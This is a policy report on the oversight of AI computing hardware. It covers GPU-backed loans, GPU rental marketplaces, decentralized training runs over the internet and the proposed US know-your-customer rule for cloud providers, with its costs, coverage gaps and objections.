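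Lenders have since become more comfortable with GPU-backed loans. In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in what Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. A $3.1 billion loan followed in May. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), it was the first of its type open to a wide range of investors, who can trade their shares of it.

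The March loan is non-recourse, so if the subsidiary fails to pay, lenders can normally claim only its assets. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* explains that CoreWeave itself guarantees the May loan. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, by the newsletter writer tscsw, describes a further protection in the March loan, which depends on a contract with Meta. If a breach of that contract is serious enough to allow termination, the lenders can stop the subsidiary's cash from reaching CoreWeave, even if nobody has ended the contract or missed a payment.

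These loans leave CoreWeave exposed to a fall in demand. Its net interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 23% of revenue, and it lost $709 million. Its shares had fallen by more than 40% in October amid fears of an AI bubble. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business".

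### What happens to the chips after a default

Under US commercial law, a lender with a valid claim on equipment can seize it after a default and sell or lease it on commercially reasonable terms. If the lender also has a claim on the shares of the subsidiary that owns the servers, it can take over the subsidiary and leave the machines running. A bankruptcy filing by the owner normally halts any seizure until a court allows it, which is one reason to keep the servers in a separate company.

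The export rules still apply after a seizure, so a lender that wants to ship seized H100s to China needs a licence like any other exporter. But if a lender in Texas sells 2,000 H100s to a buyer in Ohio, nothing is exported, so the lender normally has no duty under the chip controls to report the sale. This leaves a gap in coverage for ordinary domestic auctions, although the lender does face limits if it knows that the buyer plans to export the chips illegally.

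The clearest precedents come from Bitcoin mining. Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after the price of Bitcoin fell and the company's electricity costs rose. In early 2023, it agreed to hand over more than 27,000 mining machines to one of its lenders, the Bitcoin finance company NYDIG, to clear a $38.6 million debt, or about $1,400 per machine. Core Scientific kept operating its sites, left bankruptcy in January 2024 and announced its first big hosting deal with CoreWeave that June.

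Two subsidiaries of IREN, then called Iris Energy, defaulted in late 2022 on about $103 million in loans from NYDIG that were secured by mining machines. The subsidiaries lost the machines, but the parent company kept its land and power connections and later used some of its sites for GPUs.

The hardware in both cases was ASICs, whereas the failure of a GPU cloud would put equipment on the market that can run AI models. A lender would have good reason to keep a large cluster together, because servers with a fast network and a paying tenant are worth more than the same servers in boxes. CoreWeave reports that it has found new contracts for older A100s after their first contracts ended. A small provider's thirty servers are easier to sell one by one, and a broker may be the only practical buyer. Small failures could therefore scatter chips more widely than a large one, even though they involve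 far fewer chips.

### Who already watches the large firms

A listed company has to publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks. Anyone can learn from CoreWeave's filings how much power it uses, how much it owes and how far it depends on Microsoft. But investors do not need everything a regulator would want. The prospectus gave a GPU count for each year, while the corresponding passage in the 2025 annual report gives only the number of data centres and megawatts. Customers that account for less than 10% of revenue can remain anonymous, yet a customer accounting for 1% of CoreWeave's expected 2026 revenue would spend about $130 million, enough to rent thousands of GPUs for a year.

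Lenders see more than shareholders do. They check that the servers exist and that the customers can pay. But they keep what they learn private, and they care mainly about getting repaid. CoreWeave did not publicly name the customers behind a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they were Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. The loan lets CoreWeave reassign the capacity to other customers under certain conditions, so a lender that examined every original user might later be financing capacity for someone else.

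NVIDIA held nearly 18 million CoreWeave shares when the company went public, and it decides which clouds get its newest chips first. Its Exemplar Cloud programme tests partners' performance against NVIDIA's own targets. These tests could reveal a poorly built cluster, but they are not designed to find a customer hiding behind a shell company. NVIDIA could require identity checks as a condition of supply, but it would be an awkward substitute for a regulator because it earns more when its partners grow.

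Large customers want proof that their data and models are safe. CoreWeave has certifications under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards for which outside auditors check matters such as access controls and data protection. Microsoft or Meta may ask for more in its contract, but mainly to protect itself, and neither has much reason to investigate CoreWeave's other customers.

CoreWeave's billing system already contains some of the information a reporting rule would need. Its long-term contracts set a price per GPU per hour, so the company knows how many GPUs each customer has reserved and for how long. If a customer reserves 10,000 H100s for thirty days, those GPUs can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision. But CoreWeave cannot tell from billing data alone whether the customer is training one model or answering millions of separate requests.

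### What remains for small private firms

Suppose a company in Ohio with no public shareholders or lenders buys 400 used H100s from a broker and rents them to start-ups. It may have no direct relationship with NVIDIA, and its customers are too small to demand an audit. At CoreWeave's 2024 level of power per GPU, it would need less than 0.6 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area.

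The company must still obey the export controls and US sanctions, which prohibit business with listed people and organisations. Its bank and landlord will know something about it. But the company, its bank and its landlord have no general duty to ask who is using the GPUs.

Large cloud companies can also receive little public scrutiny while they are private, so whether a firm is listed can matter as much for oversight as its size. CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs before it published its first detailed accounts in March 2025. Until then, the public relied on interviews and announcements, although lenders and large customers knew more. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought NVIDIA chips in large numbers, was also private.

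The main argument against heavier rules for small providers is that these companies give AI developers an alternative to the hyperscalers. Venturo told Runtime that CoreWeave's first outside customers came because they could not afford the large clouds' GPU prices. Runtime also cited an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which CoreWeave's 2023 prices were well below those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Small providers also matter for access, because Microsoft and Google develop AI and a start-up that can rent only from them depends on its competitors for an essential input.

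CoreWeave's later history makes this argument weaker for the largest neoclouds. CoreWeave earns two-thirds of its revenue from Microsoft, so it adds to a hyperscaler's capacity more than it competes with one. Smaller clouds may do more for start-ups and university researchers, who need a few dozen GPUs for a few weeks and cannot sign a five-year contract.

Compliance costs would fall hardest on small clouds. If identity checks cost each provider $500,000 a year, CoreWeave would spend about 0.004% of its expected 2026 revenue on them. A cloud with revenue of $7 million would spend about 7%, which could be its entire profit. Exempting small providers would avoid that problem, but it would leave the firms that investors and lenders watch least with no customer checks. A simpler check for small providers, perhaps using an outside verification service, would cost less and still leave a record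 of who rented the chips.

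## Online marketplaces that rent out other people's GPUs

A GPU marketplace lists other people's machines for rent, collects the payment and keeps a commission. It need not own any chips itself. Vast.ai, one of the best-known platforms, advertises more than 10,000 GPUs, some in certified data centres and some in people's homes. These marketplaces gave the owners of idle mining cards one way to earn money from AI. The people renting out machines on them include the smallest suppliers that a system of customer checks would have to cover.

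### How a rental works

On Vast.ai, the owner of a machine (the host) installs Linux, NVIDIA's drivers and the platform's own software. The host then sets an hourly price and a date until which the machine will stay available. A host with eight cards can rent them out together or split them among several customers. Renters search the listings by card, memory, network speed and price. Accepting an offer fixes its terms. The renter then logs in to a container, an isolated workspace on the host's machine.

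On Akash, a marketplace that runs on a blockchain, renters describe the hardware they need and hosts bid for the job.

The cheaper listings on Vast.ai offer an RTX 3090 for about $0.14 an hour, an RTX 4090 for $0.29 and an H100 for $1.65. The minimum deposit is $5.

### The hardware on offer

On its page for prospective hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai invites "homelabs" with one to four servers, "GPU farms" with five or more, and professional data centres. On another page, *For Neoclouds*, it offers cloud companies 75% of the revenue from renting out their spare capacity. The listings therefore mix gaming cards with the chips that large AI companies use, but Vast.ai's pages for hosts do not give the share of each. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) reports that Vast.ai has about 2,000 budget machines, with cards from the RTX 3060 to the A4000.

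That study also found cards moving from AI back to mining. When software for mining a new coin, Pearl, became available, the share of budget machines in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median price rose by 38%. Prices of data-centre GPUs, which Pearl miners used less, rose by 15% over the same period, so the study attributes the other 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that the two prices would otherwise have followed the same trend. A card's use can evidently change within weeks, which would make any register of "AI hardware" that included such cards hard to keep up to date.

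Akash Network began recruiting individual owners in early 2026 through a programme called Homenode, which at first accepted RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s and one workstation model. But listings can overstate what a renter can get. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the marketplace for SemiAnalysis and described the results in *Akash Network*. The marketplace claimed 64 active providers and seemed to offer many consumer cards, but the reviewers could not obtain an H100 or H200, and their requests for consumer cards went unanswered.

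### Who has to show identification

The platforms' own pages ask for much more from some users than from others.

| User | What the platform asks for |
|---|---|
| Vast.ai renter | a verified email address and a prepaid balance, by card or cryptocurrency |
| Vast.ai host | identity verification and a signed hosting agreement |
| Vast.ai data-centre host | also the owner's government ID, business records, a security certificate and proof of a link to the building |
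| Akash renter using the Console website | a credit card |
| Akash Homenode host | an account, with details such as name and email address |

Vast.ai's *Datacenter status* page lists the requirements for data-centre hosts. The company also documents who owns these businesses and where their money comes from, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. These checks are close to those a bank would make on its customers, but they apply to Vast.ai's suppliers. Vast.ai checks hosts because renters worry about who can see their data. A KYC duty is meant to identify the renter instead, and the published sign-up steps for renters do not include an identity document.

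A card payment leaves a traceable record, since the bank that issued the card has normally identified its holder. But the platform may learn little more than a name, and the cardholder may be paying for someone else. A cryptocurrency payment can reveal less, depending on what information the payment processor asks for.

Some platforms rely on users' declarations. RunPod requires users to state that they are not on US sanctions lists and are not in, or controlled by entities in, certain embargoed places, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. China is not among those places, so an ordinary company in Shanghai could truthfully make this declaration.

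### Who would count as the provider

Customer checks are simplest when the company that owns the machines also deals with the customer. A marketplace separates those roles. On Vast.ai, each rental is a contract between host and renter, but Vast.ai opens the renter's account and takes the money, and the host has no established way to message the renter. Renters also know little about hosts. In their review *Vast.ai*, Nanos and colleagues found that the platform disclosed a host's country but not its name. The machine they tested was in Czechia, and they could only guess who owned it from its internet address.

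The platforms' terms do not establish who the provider is. Akash Network calls those who lease out the hardware "compute providers". Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* calls Vast.ai the "Service Provider", but only for the purposes of data protection. NVIDIA runs a site that matches customers with cloud companies, and its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* limit NVIDIA's role to connecting the two.

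Who must verify customers under a KYC duty would depend on how the law defines an IaaS provider. In practice, the platform is the best candidate because only it deals with both hosts and renters. If the duty fell on hosts, a student with one RTX 4090 would have to verify customers, and a US rule might not bind a host in Czechia. Akash is a harder case because its marketplace is a blockchain network. The company behind its Console website could check the people who rent there, since Akash Network describes the Console as a managed service. But in a rental made without the Console, there may be no company between the host and the renter. If the host is also outside the law's reach, nobody has a duty to verify the customer.

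### The 2024 reports about engineers in China

In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers in China were renting advanced NVIDIA chips abroad through brokers and paying in cryptocurrency to stay anonymous. According to Zuhair's summary in *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*, the article's main example was a Bitcoin miner who had raised money from investors and installed 300 servers with H100s in a data centre in Brisbane. Zuhair noted that the practice broke no US law at the time.

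The Brisbane site was more like a small neocloud, although the coverage described these services as "decentralized". If each server held eight H100s, as is common, the building contained 2,400 H100s, with a total TPP of about 38 million. That is more than three times the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, so a seller supplying such a site today would need a licence if it knew that the site would serve Chinese companies.

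The rule is the clearest development since 2024. The new limit equals about 760 H100s in one data centre, far more than a typical small host owns. The 2024 gap in coverage therefore remains for these hosts, now largely because they fall below the threshold. How much computing power people in China have rented through true marketplaces is still unknown, because there is no public count of renters by country.

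### Why scattered cards are slow to train a model

Whether this matters for frontier AI depends partly on whether many small rentals can add up to one large training run. Chips that train a model together in a data centre normally combine their results several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for that.

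Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. Training it took about 235,000 updates. With the simplest method, each participant would send and receive one 32-bit number for every parameter, a total of about 43 trillion bits per update. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one update would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

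Developers have found three main ways to send less data. The first is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the copies are combined, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500. The resulting model is slightly worse, and the penalty grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has an effect similar to losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as one in a data centre.

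The second is to compress each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each participant saves whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next round.

Both methods normally require every participant to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most consumer cards. The third method splits the model so that each machine holds only a few layers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compressed the signals passing between layers by a factor of about 100. Machines holding the same layers averaged only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. Splitting suits larger models because widening the layers increases the computation faster than the data they pass on.

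### The largest runs over the internet

The table compares two runs from 2026 with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect. The compute for Covenant-72B is estimated using the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each |
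| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | on average 17 participants, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | up to about 60 outside machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system scored each contribution and rewarded the useful ones. Participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging results for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

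Covenant-72B shows that distant servers can train a model together over the internet, but its participants were not hobbyists. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of cheap AI hardware, reports a $600,000 quote for a system with eight B200s. At that price, 17 participants would need about $10 million of equipment, all built around export-controlled chips.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of consumer hardware because Pluralis Research, the company behind it, excluded most data-centre GPUs. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and 55% of them used an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a comparable set-up with H100s.

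Half of these machines, however, had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and all had at least 80, so they were not typical gaming PCs. Pluralis also ran its own machines throughout. After the run opened to the public, it had 44, including all of those holding the first and last layers. The outside machines used five GPU models, all of which went on sale after the Merge, so old mining rigs do not appear to have taken part.

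The organisers of these runs could also see a good deal. Pluralis authenticated every machine through a central service before admitting it, and kept records of contributors' accounts. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage from Cloudflare, a large US internet company. A government that wanted to know who had joined either run would have had someone to ask, at least while the organisers cooperated.

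### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But it found that the scale of internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

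The runs in the table suggest slower progress. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report had appeared 15 months earlier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced about a 40-fold increase over that period. The actual growth rate was roughly 5-fold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they give little reason to think the gap is closing.

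Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than finding enough chips. It compares training over the internet with two earlier networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

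The comparison with Bitcoin overstates the prospects of a training network, because Bitcoin automatically pays miners for work that anyone can check with little computation. A training network needs another source of money and must work to detect bad contributions. Frontier companies have little reason to fund one when their own data centres are more efficient.

Vast.ai lists about 10,000 GPUs in total. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small model on a cluster of RTX 5090s, gives each card a peak speed of 209.5 trillion operations per second in the usual training mode. If one customer rented 10,000 of these cards and ran them at 30% of that speed for 100 days, the cards would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 1% of what a model like Grok 4 needed, and it is below the main legal thresholds for training, of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

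Internet training still deserves some attention. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a run far behind the frontier can produce a capable model. Developers also rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can generate these attempts with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

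*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if such methods made dangerous models trainable on small clusters. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lower limits would intrude more on ordinary owners, and skilled developers might disguise their traffic.

Large companies may also spread training over several sites, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that this is a different problem for oversight. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, each of which would be hard to hide.

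### Running a finished model

Running a model takes much less coordination than training one because each machine can answer requests on its own. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on two RTX 3090s, which rent for about $0.28 an hour in total on Vast.ai.

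Running language models on rented or cheap GPUs is already routine. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, tested language models on one or two gaming cards rented through Vast.ai. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GPUs that cost $60 each.

*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one large one, while each is too small to detect. Marketplaces are easier to oversee than privately owned machines because a platform has accounts and payment records that a KYC rule could build on. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider, so no customer check would apply.

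## The proposed US identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule has not taken effect. If it did, a renter abroad could no longer open an account with only an email address and a prepaid balance, as they can on Vast.ai. The proposal has no exemption for small providers, so it would cover neoclouds and marketplaces that publish no financial accounts.

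### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The plan began as a measure against hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security notice that proposed the checks, explains that foreign hackers rented US servers, carried out an attack and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not have recorded their identities.

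The order gave Commerce 180 days, but the proposal took three years. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported that a draft rule went to the White House for review on 16 August 2023. President Biden extended the effort to AI on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110. It called for US providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to ensure that their foreign resellers also verified customers. BIS combined the requirements of both orders in its proposal of 29 January 2024.

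On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and contained the explicit instruction on foreign resellers. The instruction to check foreign customers remained in effect because it came from the 2021 order. Commerce could argue that the 2021 order also supports checks by resellers, since it mentions sub-lessees, but training reports would probably need a new legal basis.

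Commerce appears never to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bureau's work up to June 2026, discusses several AI rules but not this one. The survey is selective, but it would probably have mentioned a final rule binding every US cloud company. As far as the public record shows, US providers in December 2026 have no general duty to verify their customers' identities.

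### What a provider would have to do

The rule would apply to any US person that offers IaaS, including companies organised under US law, American citizens, anyone located in the United States, and US resellers of another company's servers. IaaS of any size would count, from a small virtual server for a hobby website to a thousand H100s. A chatbot would probably not count, because its users don't run their own software on it.

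Each provider would write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account, the provider would have to check whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. If they are all US persons, the provider would have no further duties for that account.

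For foreign customers and owners, the provider would have to collect:

- names and addresses, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- email addresses and phone numbers
- the means of payment, including the wallet address for a cryptocurrency payment
- the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account, with dates and times

The provider would then check these identities using documents, other evidence or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It could choose its own methods, but it would need a procedure for refusing or closing accounts it could not verify. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

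The ownership test leaves room for evasion. If five investors in Shanghai each own 20% of a Delaware company run by an American manager, none of them reaches the 25% threshold. Unless one of them has substantial control, the provider can treat the company as American without further checks.

Providers would also have to send Commerce a certification every year that describes their identity checks, lists their foreign resellers, and states how many customers they have and how many foreign accounts are still unverified. A new provider would have to file one before serving its first foreign customer. The government has no list of US cloud providers today, and these certifications would give it one that includes small private companies. A violation could cost a provider $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation could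 bring up to 20 years in prison.

A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. It would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them and respond. Commerce would decide on each exemption after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke it at any time. This route suits a hyperscaler that already has a large security team. Under the proposal, an industry consortium would help smaller firms by sharing tools and expertise.

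Exempt providers would still have to file AI training reports. If a provider knew or had reason to know of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to report it. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the trained model. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later notices.

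In one example in AGORA's copy, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in someone else's building. The company, not the building's owner, has to report the training.

### Which providers the rule would cover

The table applies the text to four kinds of provider.

| Provider | Example | Identity checks | Training reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | a US company renting out servers in Oregon | yes | yes |
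| US neocloud | a firm in Ohio with 400 used H100s | yes | yes |
| Foreign reseller of US capacity | a Singapore firm reselling those servers in Oregon | yes, enforced by its US supplier | yes, through its US supplier |
| Foreign cloud with its own chips | an Australian firm with H100s in Brisbane | no | no |

The proposal has a large gap in its coverage of hyperscalers, because BIS decided that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not a US provider. An Irish subsidiary that resells its parent's servers seems to fall under the rules for foreign resellers, but the proposal does not appear to cover the subsidiary at all if it owns its servers in Dublin.

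The Ohio firm would have the same basic duties as Amazon. BIS rejected an exemption for small companies, arguing that a malicious customer of even a small provider could attack the wider network. A small firm that only resells another US provider's servers could adopt that provider's programme instead of writing its own. CoreWeave could stop checking Microsoft once it had established that Microsoft was American, but Microsoft would then have to check any foreign customers it rented the same chips to.

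A US supplier must make sure that a foreign reseller has an identification programme, give Commerce a copy of the programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller has not fixed a problem. A reseller in Singapore could still lie about its customers, and its American supplier might have no way to detect this.

The rule does not cover the Brisbane data centre because a foreign company owns and runs it outside the United States. This gap applies to foreign providers of any size, so a cloud with 100,000 H100s would be as free of these duties as one with eight.

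The rule covers marketplaces only in part. It applies to US persons that offer IaaS, whether or not they own the machines, so Vast.ai, an American company, would probably count as a provider. But the checks apply only to services that a US person owns or that operate in the United States. A machine that belongs to a host in Czechia meets neither condition, even if Vast.ai lists it. A student in Ohio who rents out one RTX 4090 would also seem to count as a provider, because the rule has no minimum number of chips.

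### The case for checking AI customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough compute to develop frontier models. They mainly wanted to warn the government of sudden advances in AI and to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. They also argued that rented compute is easier to control than hardware. Sellers have little influence over a chip once they have sold it, whereas a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

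*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud companies. They would secure the models on their servers, keep records, check what customers say about their work, and act against those who break the rules. The paper argued that providers can do much of this without reading customers' data. They can use information they mostly have already to estimate how much compute a customer has used and to judge whether the work looks like large-scale training.

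To spare ordinary customers, Egan and Heim proposed checking only those above a compute threshold, which would be revised over time. The Commerce proposal would cover every foreign customer who rents a US server, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for a few hours.

An identity check adds proportionally more to the cost of a small rental than a large one. Vast.ai advertises H100s at $1.65 an hour, so renting eight for a day costs about $317. BIS estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, which is 12% of that bill. At the same rate, renting 1,000 H100s for thirty days costs about $1.2 million, and even a $4,500 check would add less than 0.4%.

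A large AI customer would find it harder to evade the checks than a hacker would. The strongest criticism of the checks came from the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce the abuse of US servers. Hackers can use stolen cards or take over someone else's account. IST, a think tank on security and technology, expected the checks to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors. But a stolen card won't pay for a thousand H100s for a month, and the owner of a hijacked account would notice the bill. A large AI customer needs a contract, a steady source of money and usually some contact with the provider's engineers. It could still hide behind a shell company, so the rules on beneficial owners matter more for AI than passport checks on individuals.

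A threshold would bring back the gap for small customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) warned that many small deployments could together match a large one, and Egan and Heim's scheme would leave out this kind of use. A provider could add up one customer's accounts, but it could not see what the same customer rented from competitors unless providers shared their records or sent them to the government.

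### Objections about cost and privacy

BIS estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide because nobody knew how many providers there were. The low figure is for 25 companies, and the high one also includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers. Most of these resellers probably don't sell IaaS, and 99% have 500 employees or fewer. The averages are about $11,000 and $93,000 per company. For a cloud provider with revenue of $7 million, the higher average would be about 1.3% of revenue.

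Smaller providers thought these figures far too low. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group made up mostly of small and medium-sized companies, compares them with a survey of global banks, which spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. A provider that signs up 1,000 foreign customers a year would pay $39,000 at the government's estimate, but between $500,000 and $4.5 million at the banks' rates.

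The banks' figures are a poor guide to the cost of opening a cloud account, because their reviews took between 31 and 210 days, which suggests a much deeper investigation than the rule requires. Vast.ai already verifies the identity of its hosts, so even a platform that rents out single gaming cards can evidently afford some checks. But $39 may well be too low for checking a company with several owners in different countries, and such companies are the customers that matter most for AI.

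The i2Coalition also argued that a provider would have to check every customer, because a foreign customer could falsely claim to be American. The proposal tells providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on such claims but does not say how much is enough. A large company can pay lawyers to settle the question, but a small one has to guess and risk a fine. The coalition wanted clear safe harbours, meaning steps that would guarantee compliance. It also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train. That would cost providers little, but customers' false statements could end up in the reports.

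Voci (2024), in a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, called for duties that vary with a provider's size and risk, and for exempting customers from allied countries if the checks went ahead. Voci also warned that small providers might avoid looking for abuse on their servers, because finding it could create legal trouble. The same problem would exist under any rule that depends on what a provider knows, including the one on training reports.

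Several organizations objected on privacy grounds. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, pointed out in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that scans of identity documents would themselves attract hackers. It expected conflict with European data protection law and questioned whether US privacy law allowed providers to hand over customer records in this way. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also raised concerns about collecting user information. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

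Commerce has not formally answered these comments because it has not issued a final rule. In the proposal, it answered an earlier round of comments from 2021. Most of those commenters generally supported verifying customers, though many worried about the cost. In response, BIS dropped a requirement to collect national identity numbers, let providers choose their own methods and created the exemption route. It did not accept that small companies should be exempt, but it asked whether small resellers would find the rule harder to follow.

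### Would customers go elsewhere?

ITIF and Voci warned that foreign customers would move to clouds outside the United States, where providers generally don't verify identity. If so, the customers with the most to hide would leave first, American companies would lose business, and the government would learn less than before.

The objection is plausible for small rentals. Someone who needs eight GPUs for a week can choose among many countries, and a marketplace makes switching easy. In the Brisbane data centre case, engineers in China were already renting abroad in 2024, when there was no US identity check to avoid. A customer who needs 10,000 of the newest chips has far fewer alternatives, and most of them depend on American chips that need export licences for many destinations. To close off these alternatives, the US government could attach customer checks to those licences. The November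 2026 rule on remote access moves in that direction for overseas data centres.

No one has measured how many customers would leave, because the US checks never started. India offers a partial test. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their reason for renting, and to keep the records for at least five years. Small companies are not exempt. Some VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, removed their physical servers from India and kept serving users there from other countries.

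VPN companies sell privacy, so they had an unusually strong reason to leave India. They could also move cheaply, unlike the owner of a data center full of H100s. The Indian case therefore supports the objection more for services that can relocate easily than for AI clouds. It also shows that a large democracy can legally impose a broad duty on cloud providers to identify their customers.

Cooperation between countries, which Egan and Heim called for in 2023, would reduce the problem. IST suggested that providers in allied countries might voluntarily join the exemption scheme's consortium if membership gave them useful information about attackers. That would help most with providers that already care about abuse. Less careful providers would have little reason to join, and evasive customers would move to them.

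### Conditions on chips exported to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) separately introduced customer checks as a condition for selling chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, an improved version of the H100 with faster memory. BIS would normally have refused such exports before. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

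The exporter must certify several things about the chips' remote users. No military or weapons user, and nobody on the relevant US restricted lists, may have remote access. The buyer must describe the KYC procedures it will use to keep such users out, and the exporter must pass that description to BIS. The exporter must also list every intended IaaS user that is located or headquartered in, or has its ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

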